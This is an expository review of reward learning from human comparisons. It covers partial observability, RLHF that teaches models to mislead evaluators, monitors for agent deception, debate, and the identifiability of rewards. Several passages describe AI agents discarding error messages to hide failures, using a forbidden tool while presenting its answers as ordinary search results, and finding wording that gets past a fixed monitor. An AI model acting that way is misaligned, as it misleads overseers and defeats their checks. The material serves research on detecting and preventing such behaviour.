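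Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two ways a policy can go wrong relative to a reference policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its overestimation error and its apparent return are both higher than the reference policy's. It looks better partly because people overestimate it more. "Deceptive" refers to this effect on people's beliefs and does not require the policy to intend anything.

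A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower underestimation error but also a lower true return, meaning that people underrate its work less but it achieves less. In the paper's illustration, a doctoral student meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser is better informed, but they have no time left to plan.

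The main theorem compares the policy that is truly best with the policy that looks best. If neither is best by the other's standard, the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best one. The proof needs only the equation above. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises the apparent return and lowers the true return, so the difference between them grows. The overestimation error must therefore rise, the underestimation error must fall, or both. A rise in overestimation error with a higher apparent return is deceptive inflation, and a fall in underestimation error with a lower true return is overjustification.

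The theorem puts no figure on the loss, which could be small.

### An example: installing software

In the paper's main example, an agent installs the drivers for a graphics card. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on the card. If it tries, it can use the normal command or add an instruction that discards error messages. The evaluator sees only the log.

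Installing the drivers earns a reward of 1, and a working CUDA installation adds 10. A failed attempt carries a penalty of 5, which rises to 5 + r if the error message is discarded, where r is how much the evaluator minds the concealment. In the paper's main experiments, r is 1.

Suppose the log shows that the drivers are installed and contains nothing about CUDA. The agent may have stopped after installing the drivers, for a return of 1, or it may have hidden a failure, for a return of 1 − 6 = −5. If the evaluator gives the hidden failure a probability of q, the apparent return is 1 − 6q. A failure that appears in the log has a return of −4. With r = 1, hiding the failure therefore looks better when 1 − 6q > −4, or when q is below 5/6 (about 83%). For other values of r, the threshold is 5/(5 + r).

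The table works out average returns from the formulas in the paper's appendix, for two of the cases that the researchers tested.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | CUDA works 50% of the time, q = 0.5: true return | Apparent return | CUDA works 10% of the time, q = 0.9: true return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA normally | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
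| Installs CUDA and discards errors | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When CUDA works half the time, the normal installation is best, but discarding errors looks better to the evaluator, so ordinary RLHF teaches the agent to discard them. The evaluator overestimates this policy by 1.5 on average, resulting in deceptive inflation.

When CUDA rarely works, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure will penalise stopping heavily. Training then favours attempting the CUDA installation, which will probably fail, because the evaluator can see that failure in the log. In this case of overjustification, the evaluator's suspicion keeps the agent from hiding errors but leads it to attempt an installation it should skip. Suspicion does less harm when the best policy leaves a clear record. If CUDA worked half the time, training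 with the same evaluator would correctly favour the normal installation.

A trusting evaluator can also teach an agent not to attempt a task. In a second example, the agent installs Python and then, optionally, the NumPy package, whose normal installer prints a message only if something goes wrong. An evaluator who sees nothing about NumPy may assume that it installed quietly. If the evaluator is 90% sure of that, and the installation works half the time, training favours an agent that never tries to install NumPy, since trying risks an error message. If the evaluator is only 10% sure, training favours a version of the command that prints a long report, even though the evaluator would rather not read it.

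Lang and colleagues also ran the learning process with simulated evaluators, varying r and the evaluator's beliefs. In the CUDA example, the learned policy changed exactly where the algebra predicts. In the NumPy example, it matched the prediction in all but four settings.

### Allowing for the evaluator's limited view

A developer who knew what evaluators believed on seeing each log could include those beliefs in the choice formula. The fitted rewards would then apply to the events the evaluators had in mind, rather than the events that produced the log. Lang and colleagues tried this on four cases, the two in the table and the two with NumPy. Ordinary RLHF learned the wrong policy in all four. The corrected method found the best policy in three, but in the case where CUDA works half the time, the agent still learned to discard errors.

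Reward learning failed in this example because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was discarding errors. The evaluator can't tell the two kinds of success apart, so their answers depend only on the average of the two rewards, weighted by how likely they believe each kind is. Suppose they consider both equally likely. A reward of 10 for each then produces the same answers as a reward of 0 for a normal success and 20 for a success with errors discarded. With the second pair of rewards, discarding errors is the best policy. Collecting more comparisons can't show which pair is correct, because every comparison would come out the same under both.

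Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty the *ambiguity*. They prove that even unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of evaluators' beliefs determine the returns only up to a constant and any change that averages to zero under every belief an evaluator could form. The change must also be one that some reward on individual states could produce. When evaluators see everything, only the constant remains, and it does not affect which policy is best. Only the constant remains in the NumPy example too, even though the evaluator's view is limited, so a limited view does not always lose information about values.

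The score of three out of four makes the method look slightly better than it is. One of the three successes, the case where CUDA rarely works, has the same ambiguity as the case that failed, and the researchers attribute that success to luck.

The bigger practical problem is that nobody has a list of what an evaluator believes after seeing each possible log. But when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes in the assumed beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred returns. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) derives error bounds for a related problem, in which the learning system has to infer what is hidden.

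Lang and Forré propose describing evaluators' beliefs more simply, in terms of features such as whether a robot's hand is holding a ball, because people watching a robot think about these rather than the probability of every sequence of joint angles. Suppose an evaluator is 80% sure that the hand in a clip has grasped the ball, and rates the clip 8 points above one where the hand is plainly empty. If the hand was only hovering in front of the ball, standard training gives those 8 points to hovering. A method that accounted for the evaluator's belief would assign 8/0.8 = 10 points to a real grasp and none to hovering. They suggest that large pretrained models might supply the features, but the paper contains no experiments. The method also requires the learning system to have information about whether the ball was really in the hand, which is easy to get in a simulator and harder elsewhere.

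### When the evaluator has the material but not the time

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. It used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a problem.

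The researchers first trained each model to imitate good examples and then applied reinforcement learning. For question answering they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on this task and the other on general votes from the chatbot comparison site Chatbot Arena. For programming they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest available tests. They chose this substitute because a pilot study had found that people test a program on two or three simple inputs. Its correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different evaluators' verdicts.

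The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the results. The readers had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them. The students had ten minutes and could run the code on their own test inputs. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after reinforcement learning. Nobody saw the same question twice.

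| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from verdicts on this task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three settings, while correctness hardly improved. In the first setting, evaluators ended up with an error rate above 50%, which is worse than guessing. Evaluators worked at least as hard as before. In programming, they spent slightly longer on outputs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so the effect was not due to a few gullible people.

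Reinforcement learning had changed the outputs in ways that made errors harder to catch with quick checks. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes argued for one answer and then for the other, which evaluators noticed. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. After training, the programming model wrote code with fewer functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators had to rely on running tests, and its wrong programs often passed every test they ran. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the first test an evaluator tried.

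Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

### How far to trust the result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work and found serious flaws in the question-answering experiment. The reward models scored arguments about a story without having the story as input, so they couldn't distinguish real quotations from invented ones. During training, the code cut off the policy's copy of each story after a few hundred tokens. In about 87% of cases, by GPT-4o's assessment, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to settle the question. When Chandna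 and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated one of the three settings, the one with rewards from general votes. This time they gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and let the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they kept the newer model but again left out or shortened the stories, accuracy barely rose above chance, though it didn't fall. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the models enough information.

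The original researchers replied in the critique's version on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that cutting off long inputs is common in training software, and that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose because people with little time can't check a long document either. This comparison is only partly convincing, because an evaluator with three minutes can still look up one suspicious quotation, which the reward model couldn't do.

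Wen and colleagues presented the question-answering result as a case of evaluators short of time, but the reward that shaped the policy lacked access to the decisive information, so the case is closer to that of the robot hand's camera. The result is therefore good evidence that a reward with no access to the facts trains a policy to persuade, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF does so when the reward model has access to them.

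The programming result holds up better. The code also truncated roughly a third of the programming problems and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Even here, the reward came from two easy tests rather than people's comparisons, so the experiment shows what happens when a policy optimises for the kind of check people tend to make.

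Chandna and colleagues agree that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they question how strong its effect is in standard training. They did not repeat the human part of the study.

Two other objections are that the evaluators had too little time and that the models are old. Evaluators had three minutes for a passage that takes about a quarter of an hour to read, and Wen and colleagues did not test other limits or more expert evaluators. The models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. A larger model might be right more often, which would leave less reward to gain from bad arguments, but it would also argue better when it was wrong. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) tested how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 could steer people towards wrong answers when instructed to. People's accuracy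 fell by 15.1 and 17.5 percentage points, respectively, compared with answering alone. Because the models were following instructions, the study shows that they can mislead people, but not whether RLHF teaches them to.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF greatly increased the share of a model's responses that received the top satisfaction rating, to more than 80%. In a test where the model acted as a shopping assistant, RLHF also made four kinds of misleading language more common: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims, and true statements chosen to give a false impression. The same training can therefore increase both ratings and misleading language, though these results don't establish that the misleading language earned the higher ratings.

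### Showing more of what happened

The direct remedy for hidden behaviour is to reveal it, as the white lines did. With AI agents, this means judging the full record of their actions as well as their final answer.

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to answer questions by searching for information. The models also had access to a tool that supplied the correct answers, but the rules forbade using it. The reward depended only on the final answer, so using the tool carried no penalty. During training, use of the tool rose from under 1% of questions to between 99.7% and 100%. In 5% to 15% of cases, the models presented the tool's answers as the result of an ordinary search.

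The researchers then added a monitor, another language model that read the whole record and tried to find violations. A third model checked each reported violation, and the agent lost reward if this model confirmed it. Forbidden use of the tool fell to zero for all three agents. The agents also answered more questions correctly without the tool, 38% to 47% compared with 16% to 33% before any training.

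Even with access to the full record, the monitor had to keep learning as the agents changed. When Li and colleagues used the same kind of monitor but stopped training it, forbidden use remained between 25% and 97%. Agents eventually found wording that got past the fixed monitor, and training reinforced that wording. The monitor didn't need to be as capable as the agent, though. One with 3 billion parameters supervised an agent with 8 billion just as successfully.

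The researchers planted the forbidden tool, so the jump to 100% shows what agents learn when an easy hidden shortcut exists, not how often such shortcuts exist. In a role-playing task where an agent could admit or conceal its mistakes or hidden aims, training on visible results did not reliably increase deception. Deception rose slightly for one model, to 93%, and fell for the other two, from 81% to 77% and from 69% to 31%. Training with the monitor reduced it to 6–9% for all three.

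### More time, and smaller things to check

More time would probably have helped the readers in Wen and colleagues' study. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who read the same passages without a time limit, so the questions were within human ability. The study did not measure how quickly errors fall as readers get more than three minutes. If evaluators need the full 15 minutes to read each passage, comparisons would cost about five times as much, and a developer might do better with fewer, more careful ones. Extra time would also do little to help evaluators who can't follow a proof however long they have.

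Splitting the work into parts can let an evaluator check it without being an expert. To accuse an agent of dishonesty, the monitor used by Li and colleagues had to name the suspicious behaviour, quote evidence from the record and explain how the evidence supported the accusation. A program first checked that the quotation appeared in the record, and a language model then judged whether the explanation followed from the quotation.

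The first of those checks is trivial, but the method failed without it. The language model acting as verifier accepted 51% of unsound accusations, compared with 1% to 7% in complete versions of the method, and agents went back to using the forbidden tool almost every time. People also have difficulty spotting invented quotations, and a program could do this part of the checking for them too.

Testing a program is also a way of splitting up a judgement, and it can fail when the tests cover too little of what the program has to do. In the study by Wen and colleagues, each problem came with 34 tests on average, but the programmers evaluating the solutions usually tried between three and five of their own. Each of these tests was sound, but the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of them. Some tasks are hard to split at all. For example, every paragraph of a report can be accurate while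 the report leaves out the finding that matters most.

### AI critics

When evaluators can't find the flaw in an answer, another AI system might point it out. In *debate*, one model gives an answer, another argues against it, and a judge decides. The hope is that the judge will recognise a flaw more easily once the second model has pointed it out.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this during training. They trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller, weaker model acted as the judge, reading each solution and voting on whether the answer was right, and its votes determined the reward. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. In the debate version, the model being trained also acted as a critic, which saw the solution and wrote a short objection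 for the judge to read. The critic's reward was high when the solver's was low.

Without a critic, the judge became steadily less reliable during training. Its approval kept rising even after the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and began to fall. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up as training continued. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed a little under half of the gap. The stability matters more than the two-point gain because, on a task without known answers, a developer couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

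Critics can also mislead the judge. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but sometimes left the critic too little room to explain a real flaw. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict it. They also cite a parallel 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solvers improved but critics learned to win with spurious objections. One difference they point to is that the starting model in that experiment could already solve most of its easier problems, whereas theirs still had to learn both to solve problems and to criticise solutions.

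The judge in these experiments was a language model. Studies with human judges, which Kenton and colleagues summarise, have had mixed results. The earliest found that short debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy on questions about long passages. A later study found that debates helped when the debaters were skilled humans but not when they were copies of GPT-4. Another found clear benefits when the debaters could read the passage and the judge couldn't. That setting resembles the robot hand's, and debate may help there mainly by revealing facts the judge can't see.

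Wen and colleagues list critiques, test generation and splitting up tasks as possible aids for evaluators, but note that most research on these aids had not tried them on subtle, misleading errors. They tested a different aid, a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It had been almost perfect at recognising a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on models that had learned to mislead through RLHF.

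### Waiting for the consequences

Evaluators can also postpone the comparison until they know the outcome. In the NumPy example, a silent log could mean that the package installed correctly or that the agent never tried to install it. An evaluator can tell which happened by waiting to see whether the next program that needs NumPy runs or crashes. Apparent and true returns then agree, and the evaluator prefers the normal, quiet installation.

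Waiting for later consequences would help less in the CUDA example. Whether the agent stopped or hid a failed attempt, the machine lacks CUDA, and a program that needs it will crash. The evaluator could tell the two cases apart only if the failed attempt had also damaged something. Later consequences help when the possible explanations lead to different outcomes, and the worst concealment may be the kind where the outcomes differ only after it is too late for the evaluator to act on the difference.

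Delaying judgement also causes problems. The policy in training changes while evaluators wait, and by the time a piece of medical or financial advice has proved good or bad, many other things will have influenced the result. Lang and colleagues mention an option that would take less effort, which is to combine many quick judgements of what is visible with a few based on a full investigation. They also suggest letting evaluators question the policy about what it did. That would remove the need to guess if the answers were true, but no one has yet found a reliable way to guarantee that they are.

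## What a comparison reveals about the reward

Reward learning could still fail if evaluators saw everything, agreed on what they wanted and answered as many questions as the developer liked, because a comparison is evidence about the reward only under some assumption about how people choose. If that assumption is exactly right, unlimited comparisons are enough to identify the best policy. Otherwise, the harm depends on how people's real choices differ from it.

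### What unlimited comparisons determine

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what a developer could learn from every possible comparison. When people compare whole runs, their choice rates determine every difference in return. The proof only turns the choice formula around:

return of A − return of B = (1/β) × log( P(A preferred to B) / P(B preferred to A) )

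If evaluators choose A over B 88% of the time and β is 1, A's return is higher than B's by log(0.88/0.12), or about 2. A developer can set one run's return to zero and compare every other run with it. This gives the return of every run, up to a constant added to all of them. The constant shifts every policy's average return equally, so it doesn't change which policy is best. Lang and colleagues started from this result and showed how it can fail when evaluators have a limited view of the runs.

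The developer doesn't need to know β to rank policies, because assuming the wrong value multiplies every return by the same positive number. A wrong value does matter for language models trained with a penalty for leaving the starting policy, because doubling the learned rewards has the same effect as doubling η.

The result relies on evaluators making mistakes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. But an evaluator who never errs prefers winning to the safe option, and the safe option to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11.

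If evaluators' errors follow the choice formula, the developer can infer the size of the prize from them. At β = 0.1, evaluators pick the win over the safe option 71% of the time if the prize is 9 and 75% of the time if it is 11, so the developer could tell the two prizes apart with about a thousand comparisons. At β = 1, evaluators choose wrongly only once in 8,100 comparisons for a prize of 9 and once in 60,000 for a prize of 11, so the developer would need tens of thousands of comparisons to tell them apart.

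Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the exact pattern of errors that the formula assumes. Suppose the prize is 30, β is 1, and evaluators answer at random 10% of the time, but the developer fits the plain formula. Evaluators pick the win over the safe option 95% of the time, and the safe option over the loss equally often. The fitted reward therefore places the win and the loss equally far from the safe option, so the gamble appears to be worth 0 on average, when its true average is 10. Allowing for random answers would correct this in principle, but gaps of 10 and 30 produce almost identical choice rates, and telling them apart would take on the order of a hundred million comparisons.

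### When the reward at each step stays unknown

The returns of whole runs don't determine the reward at each step. Suppose a robot handles one parcel per run. One reward function gives it 10 for delivering the parcel. Another gives it 4 for picking the parcel up and 6 for delivering it, and takes the 4 back if the run ends before delivery. Every run has the same return under both, so no comparison of whole runs can distinguish them.

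The split reward is a case of *potential shaping*. Each situation has a number, called its potential, and the reward for each step is the ordinary reward plus the change in potential. Over a whole run, these changes add up to a constant. The shaping is harmless when the developer only wants the best policy for the same environment, and it can speed up learning.

It matters when the environment changes. Suppose the developer moves the robot to a warehouse where it works without a break and can carry any number of parcels. Picking up a parcel takes one minute and delivering it takes five more. Under the split reward, the best policy is to hoard parcels, which earns 4 a minute, while delivering them earns only about 1.7. The fitted reward could also be anything in places the robot could not reach in training, such as behind a door that was always locked, because no evaluator judged what happens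 there.

Comparing parts of runs reveals more than comparing whole runs. Skalse and colleagues show that if evaluators compare clips of every length, down to single steps, and follow the choice formula, their choices determine the reward of every step that can occur. For example, comparing a clip of the robot picking up a parcel with one of it standing still would distinguish the simple reward from the split one.

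Comparing outcomes directly can reveal more about a reward than observing what people do. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from a person's actions, which reveal at most what each action is worth on average over its possible results. Suppose a jump ends in a landing 90% of the time and a fall 10% of the time, and is worth 0 on average. A landing could be worth 1 and a fall −9, or, absurdly, a landing −10 and a fall 90. If a slippery floor doubles the chance of a fall, jumping is worth −1 with the sensible values and +10 with the absurd ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that even a small change in these chances can leave the inferred reward unconstrained, which is a concern when someone learns a reward in simulation and uses it on a real robot. A direct comparison of a landing with a fall would rule out the absurd values.

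In practice, though, the clips in a comparison usually have the same length, so the comparison can't show whether a constant has been added to the reward at every step. If runs can end early, that constant can reverse what the agent should do. An agent that loses 1 at each step until it reaches a goal should get there as fast as it can. If 2 is added to the reward at every step, the agent earns 1 per step until it reaches the goal, so it should stay away forever.

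Knox and colleagues found that this ruined learning in their experiments unless they included clips that continued past the end of the task, where every step has a reward of 0. They suggest that the common practice of giving every run the same length, as in the 2017 robot experiments, may be partly due to this problem.

### Do people add up rewards?

The choice formula assumes that people compare the sums of the rewards in two clips. Knox and colleagues argue that people instead compare *regret*, which is how much each clip loses against the best possible behaviour. In a task without chance events,

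regret = best return available at the start − (reward collected + best return available at the end)

Suppose again that the agent gets a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. Two three-step clips start ten steps from the goal, so the best possible return from there is −10. In one clip the agent walks towards the goal and ends seven steps from it, while in the other it walks away and ends thirteen steps from it.

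| | Reward collected | Best return from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks towards the goal | −3 | −7 | −10 − (−3 − 7) = 0 |
| Walks away from the goal | −3 | −13 | −10 − (−3 − 13) = 6 |

The rewards in each clip sum to −3, so the usual formula predicts that people will pick each one half the time. If people instead choose by regret, with β = 1, they pick the clip of the agent walking towards the goal 99.8% of the time.

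The two accounts can also favour opposite clips. In another of the paper's examples, one car is speeding towards a brick wall when the clip ends, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward for damage, yet most people would say it did better. In games such as chess, where the reward comes only at the end, almost every short clip has the same sum of rewards.

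Regret would also explain why evaluators of the racing game Enduro gave credit for progress towards overtaking a car before the score changed. In a task without chance, regret and summed reward predict the same choices between whole runs from the same start, but their predictions can differ when people compare clips.

Knox and colleagues define regret so that luck doesn't affect it. By this definition, buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins. They suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or how a question is asked can influence which they judge.

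If people choose by regret, unlimited comparisons reveal the best policies even when evaluators never err and runs vary in length. A clip has zero regret only if every action in it was the best available, so the clips that no other clip beats show the best actions in every situation. This holds only for the environment where people made the comparisons. Regret depends on an action's average value, so choices based on it can't separate the values of the action's possible outcomes, such as a landing and a fall. Evaluators who ignore luck reveal more about what to do in that environment than evaluators who count it, but less about what to do in other environments.

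The assumption is also demanding, because evaluators must be able to recognise the best behaviour. For example, someone who doesn't know the shortest route can't tell how much longer a detour is.

### Testing the two accounts on people

Knox and colleagues tested which account fits real choices by asking online workers to compare clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each square of ordinary road cost $1 and each square of brick road $2. Coins added $1 and roadblocks cost $1. The workers read the rules and played practice rounds before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. The researchers dropped people who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

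They then measured how well each account predicted choices not used to fit it. The cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for treating every comparison as a coin toss. These losses mean that people's actual answers were given a typical probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%. Regret was better, but neither account predicted individual answers well. A more direct test used only pairs with the same difference in summed reward. People still tended to prefer the clip in which the van ended up better placed than it started, which summed reward can't explain.

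The choice of account mattered most when there was little data. With between about 18 and 90 comparisons, learning based on regret found a nearly optimal route for the van more often than learning based on summed reward. With 180 or more, both methods always found one, but the routes learned from regret were usually slightly better. These results include an extra batch of comparisons that the researchers gathered specifically to help the summed-reward method. Without that batch, its policies did worse than a van moving at random.

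The experiment covers one small task with rules that people had just learned, so it gives little evidence of how strongly regret influences judgements of essays or robot arms. Using regret also takes more computation, because the fitting procedure has to estimate the best possible behaviour for every reward function it tries. Knox and colleagues did this by preparing a set of policies in advance. The estimate is much harder to make in a game with realistic graphics than on a grid.

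### Treating regret as if it were reward

A method that assumes people choose by adding up rewards taught robots to do backflips, which is puzzling if people don't choose that way. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when people choose by regret but developers fit the usual formula. The fitted function then approximates the *optimal advantage*, which is 0 for the best action in a situation and negative for any worse one. In the example with the goal, a step towards it scores 0 and a step away scores −2. Developers mistake these numbers for rewards and train a policy on them.

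If the scores are exact, the mistake does no harm, because the best policies are the same as under the true reward. A policy can earn at most 0, and it earns 0 only by always taking a best action. Training can even be faster, because each score already includes the long-run consequences of the action. In simulations, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with these scores than with the true reward.

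Fitted values cause trouble because comparisons of equal-length clips can't determine a constant added to the reward at every step. Suppose the fitted function is 1.5 too high everywhere. A step towards the goal then scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5, so an agent that paces back and forth gains 1 every two steps. It can do that forever, and eventually earn more than the 15 it would get by walking ten steps to the goal, which ends the task. If such loops lose points instead, an agent can score higher by ending a task that it should continue.

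Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 training runs on small grid tasks. They compared policies trained on the fitted function with policies that took the highest-scoring action each time, a choice that doesn't change when a constant is added to every score. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop predicted which method did better. Adding clips that ran past the end of the task brought the fitted values closer to the correct ones but didn't fully fix them. The usual method can therefore work well despite a wrong account of human choice, but the researchers warn against relying on it because a bias towards ending or prolonging tasks can easily remain.

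Knox and colleagues also use regret to make sense of how developers train chatbots. Training usually treats each reply as a complete task and ignores its effect on later turns, which is hard to justify if the learned reward measures only a reply's immediate value. But if evaluators compare replies by regret, they have already taken the rest of the conversation into account, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct. The code is the same under both interpretations. Knox and colleagues did not test the idea on language models, and it works only as far as evaluators can foresee where a conversation will go.

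### Which mistakes about people are harmless

Regret is one of many alternatives to the standard model of human choice. A more general approach is to ask which errors in the assumed model still allow a good reward to be learned. The most complete answers are for inverse reinforcement learning, which learns from actions, so they apply to comparisons only by analogy.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied several common assumptions about how people act. If the developer assumes that people always act optimally, no departure from that assumption is safe. Under Boltzmann rationality, a more forgiving assumption that is the counterpart of the choice formula, people take an action more often the more it is worth in the long run, and β sets how much more often. A reward inferred under this assumption leads to the correct best policies as long as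 people take the best action in each situation more often than any other. For example, if a driver usually picks the best route, the inferred reward will still favour it, whether the driver's mistakes are random or come from a weakness for the scenic road.

Training rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters too. The Boltzmann assumption tolerates much less error here. It recovers the full ranking if only the value of β is wrong, but not otherwise. The driver's weakness for the scenic road, for example, would look like a real preference for it over other slow routes.

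Mistakes about the *discount rate* or the environment are more serious. The discount rate sets how much less a person values a reward for each step of delay, and the environment determines how likely an action is to lead to each result. In 2022 Skalse and Abate showed that any error in either removes the guarantee of finding the best policies, but they presumed that a small error would leave the learned reward roughly right.

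Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that even an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount rate or environment can put the learned reward at a distance of about 0.5 from the true reward, on a scale where 0 means that the two rank all policies identically and 1 is the maximum. That is close to the distance between two unrelated rewards.

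Potential shaping explains how a tiny error in the discount rate can do so much damage. The changes in potential cancel only if the calculation uses the right rate. With a slightly wrong rate, a small fraction of the potential remains at each step. Potentials can be arbitrarily large without affecting behaviour at the right rate, so the remainder can be large too.

Even a slight habit, such as favouring the option on the left, can reverse the inferred preference when someone barely prefers one option. That person chooses almost at random, and so does someone with an equally weak opposite preference, so their behaviour is almost identical. The distance measure ignores how strongly people care, so it counts the reversal as a total failure even if the person would hardly notice the difference.

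These worst cases show that a developer can't rely on a nearly correct account of human behaviour, but they don't show that such an account usually fails. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that ruling out some reward functions in advance could avoid the bad cases, as long as the true one isn't ruled out too. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong assumptions about people caused large errors in the inferred reward and more accurate assumptions reduced them.

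Because the clips in a comparison are short, discounting hardly affects which one a person prefers. This avoids part of the difficulty over discounting, but it also means the answers reveal little about the discount rate. Under the usual formula, they reveal nothing about it when each clip is a single step. The developer still has to choose a rate for training, and the best policy often depends on that rate.

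### Can behaviour separate values from irrationality?

Learning a person's values and their habits of choice together, from the same data, still requires assumptions like these. In the choice formula, reversing the signs of β and every return leaves the choice rates unchanged. A person who wants to reach the goal and usually picks the better clip therefore gives the same answers as one who wants to avoid it and usually picks the worse clip by their own standard, and more comparisons can't tell them apart. Developers choose between the two cases by assuming that β is positive, meaning that people tend to pick what they value more.

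A preference for simple explanations is not enough to make a learning algorithm choose the first one, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued in a 2018 paper whose title begins *Occam's razor is insufficient*. As Skalse and Abate summarise it, an algorithm that learns values and behaviour together from a single stream of data, and looks for the simplest pair overall, will always have some degenerate solutions available. These are simple and fit the data but get the person's values badly wrong.

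The argument has two premises that a developer can reject. One is that everything comes from a single stream of observed behaviour. In 2019, Shah and colleagues learned the account of behaviour and the reward in separate steps, but ran into significant practical problems. The other is that simplicity is the only guide, when psychology also offers evidence. For example, people prefer immediate rewards much more strongly than steady discounting would predict, and many people avoid risk. Researchers have built both tendencies into inverse reinforcement learning.

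Both responses add outside assumptions about people, which the theorem implies is necessary, so neither shows that it is wrong. Asking people why they chose something provides more evidence, but using it requires assuming that their explanations are mostly accurate. The assumption that people usually choose what they want is hardly controversial when they are judging a backflip. It is more doubtful when someone asks a chatbot for reassurance at two in the morning, because their choice could reflect either what they value or a lapse they would regret.

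### People who are still learning

All these accounts treat a person's way of choosing as fixed, but people often learn what is good while they choose. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers, so their early choices are a poor guide to their tastes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, analysed what an observer can infer from such a person's actions without seeing how much reward they get.

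What a person's choices reveal about the reward depends on how the person learns. Suppose an observer knows only that the person's average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero over time. The observer can then find the best option by predicting that it is the person's latest choice. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the person's.

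The observer can't learn how much the person values the options they didn't choose. A viewer who has learned their own tastes well and watches only thrillers might dislike everything else or might like all genres equally. These choices are enough to recommend another thriller, but not to choose a film when no thrillers are available.

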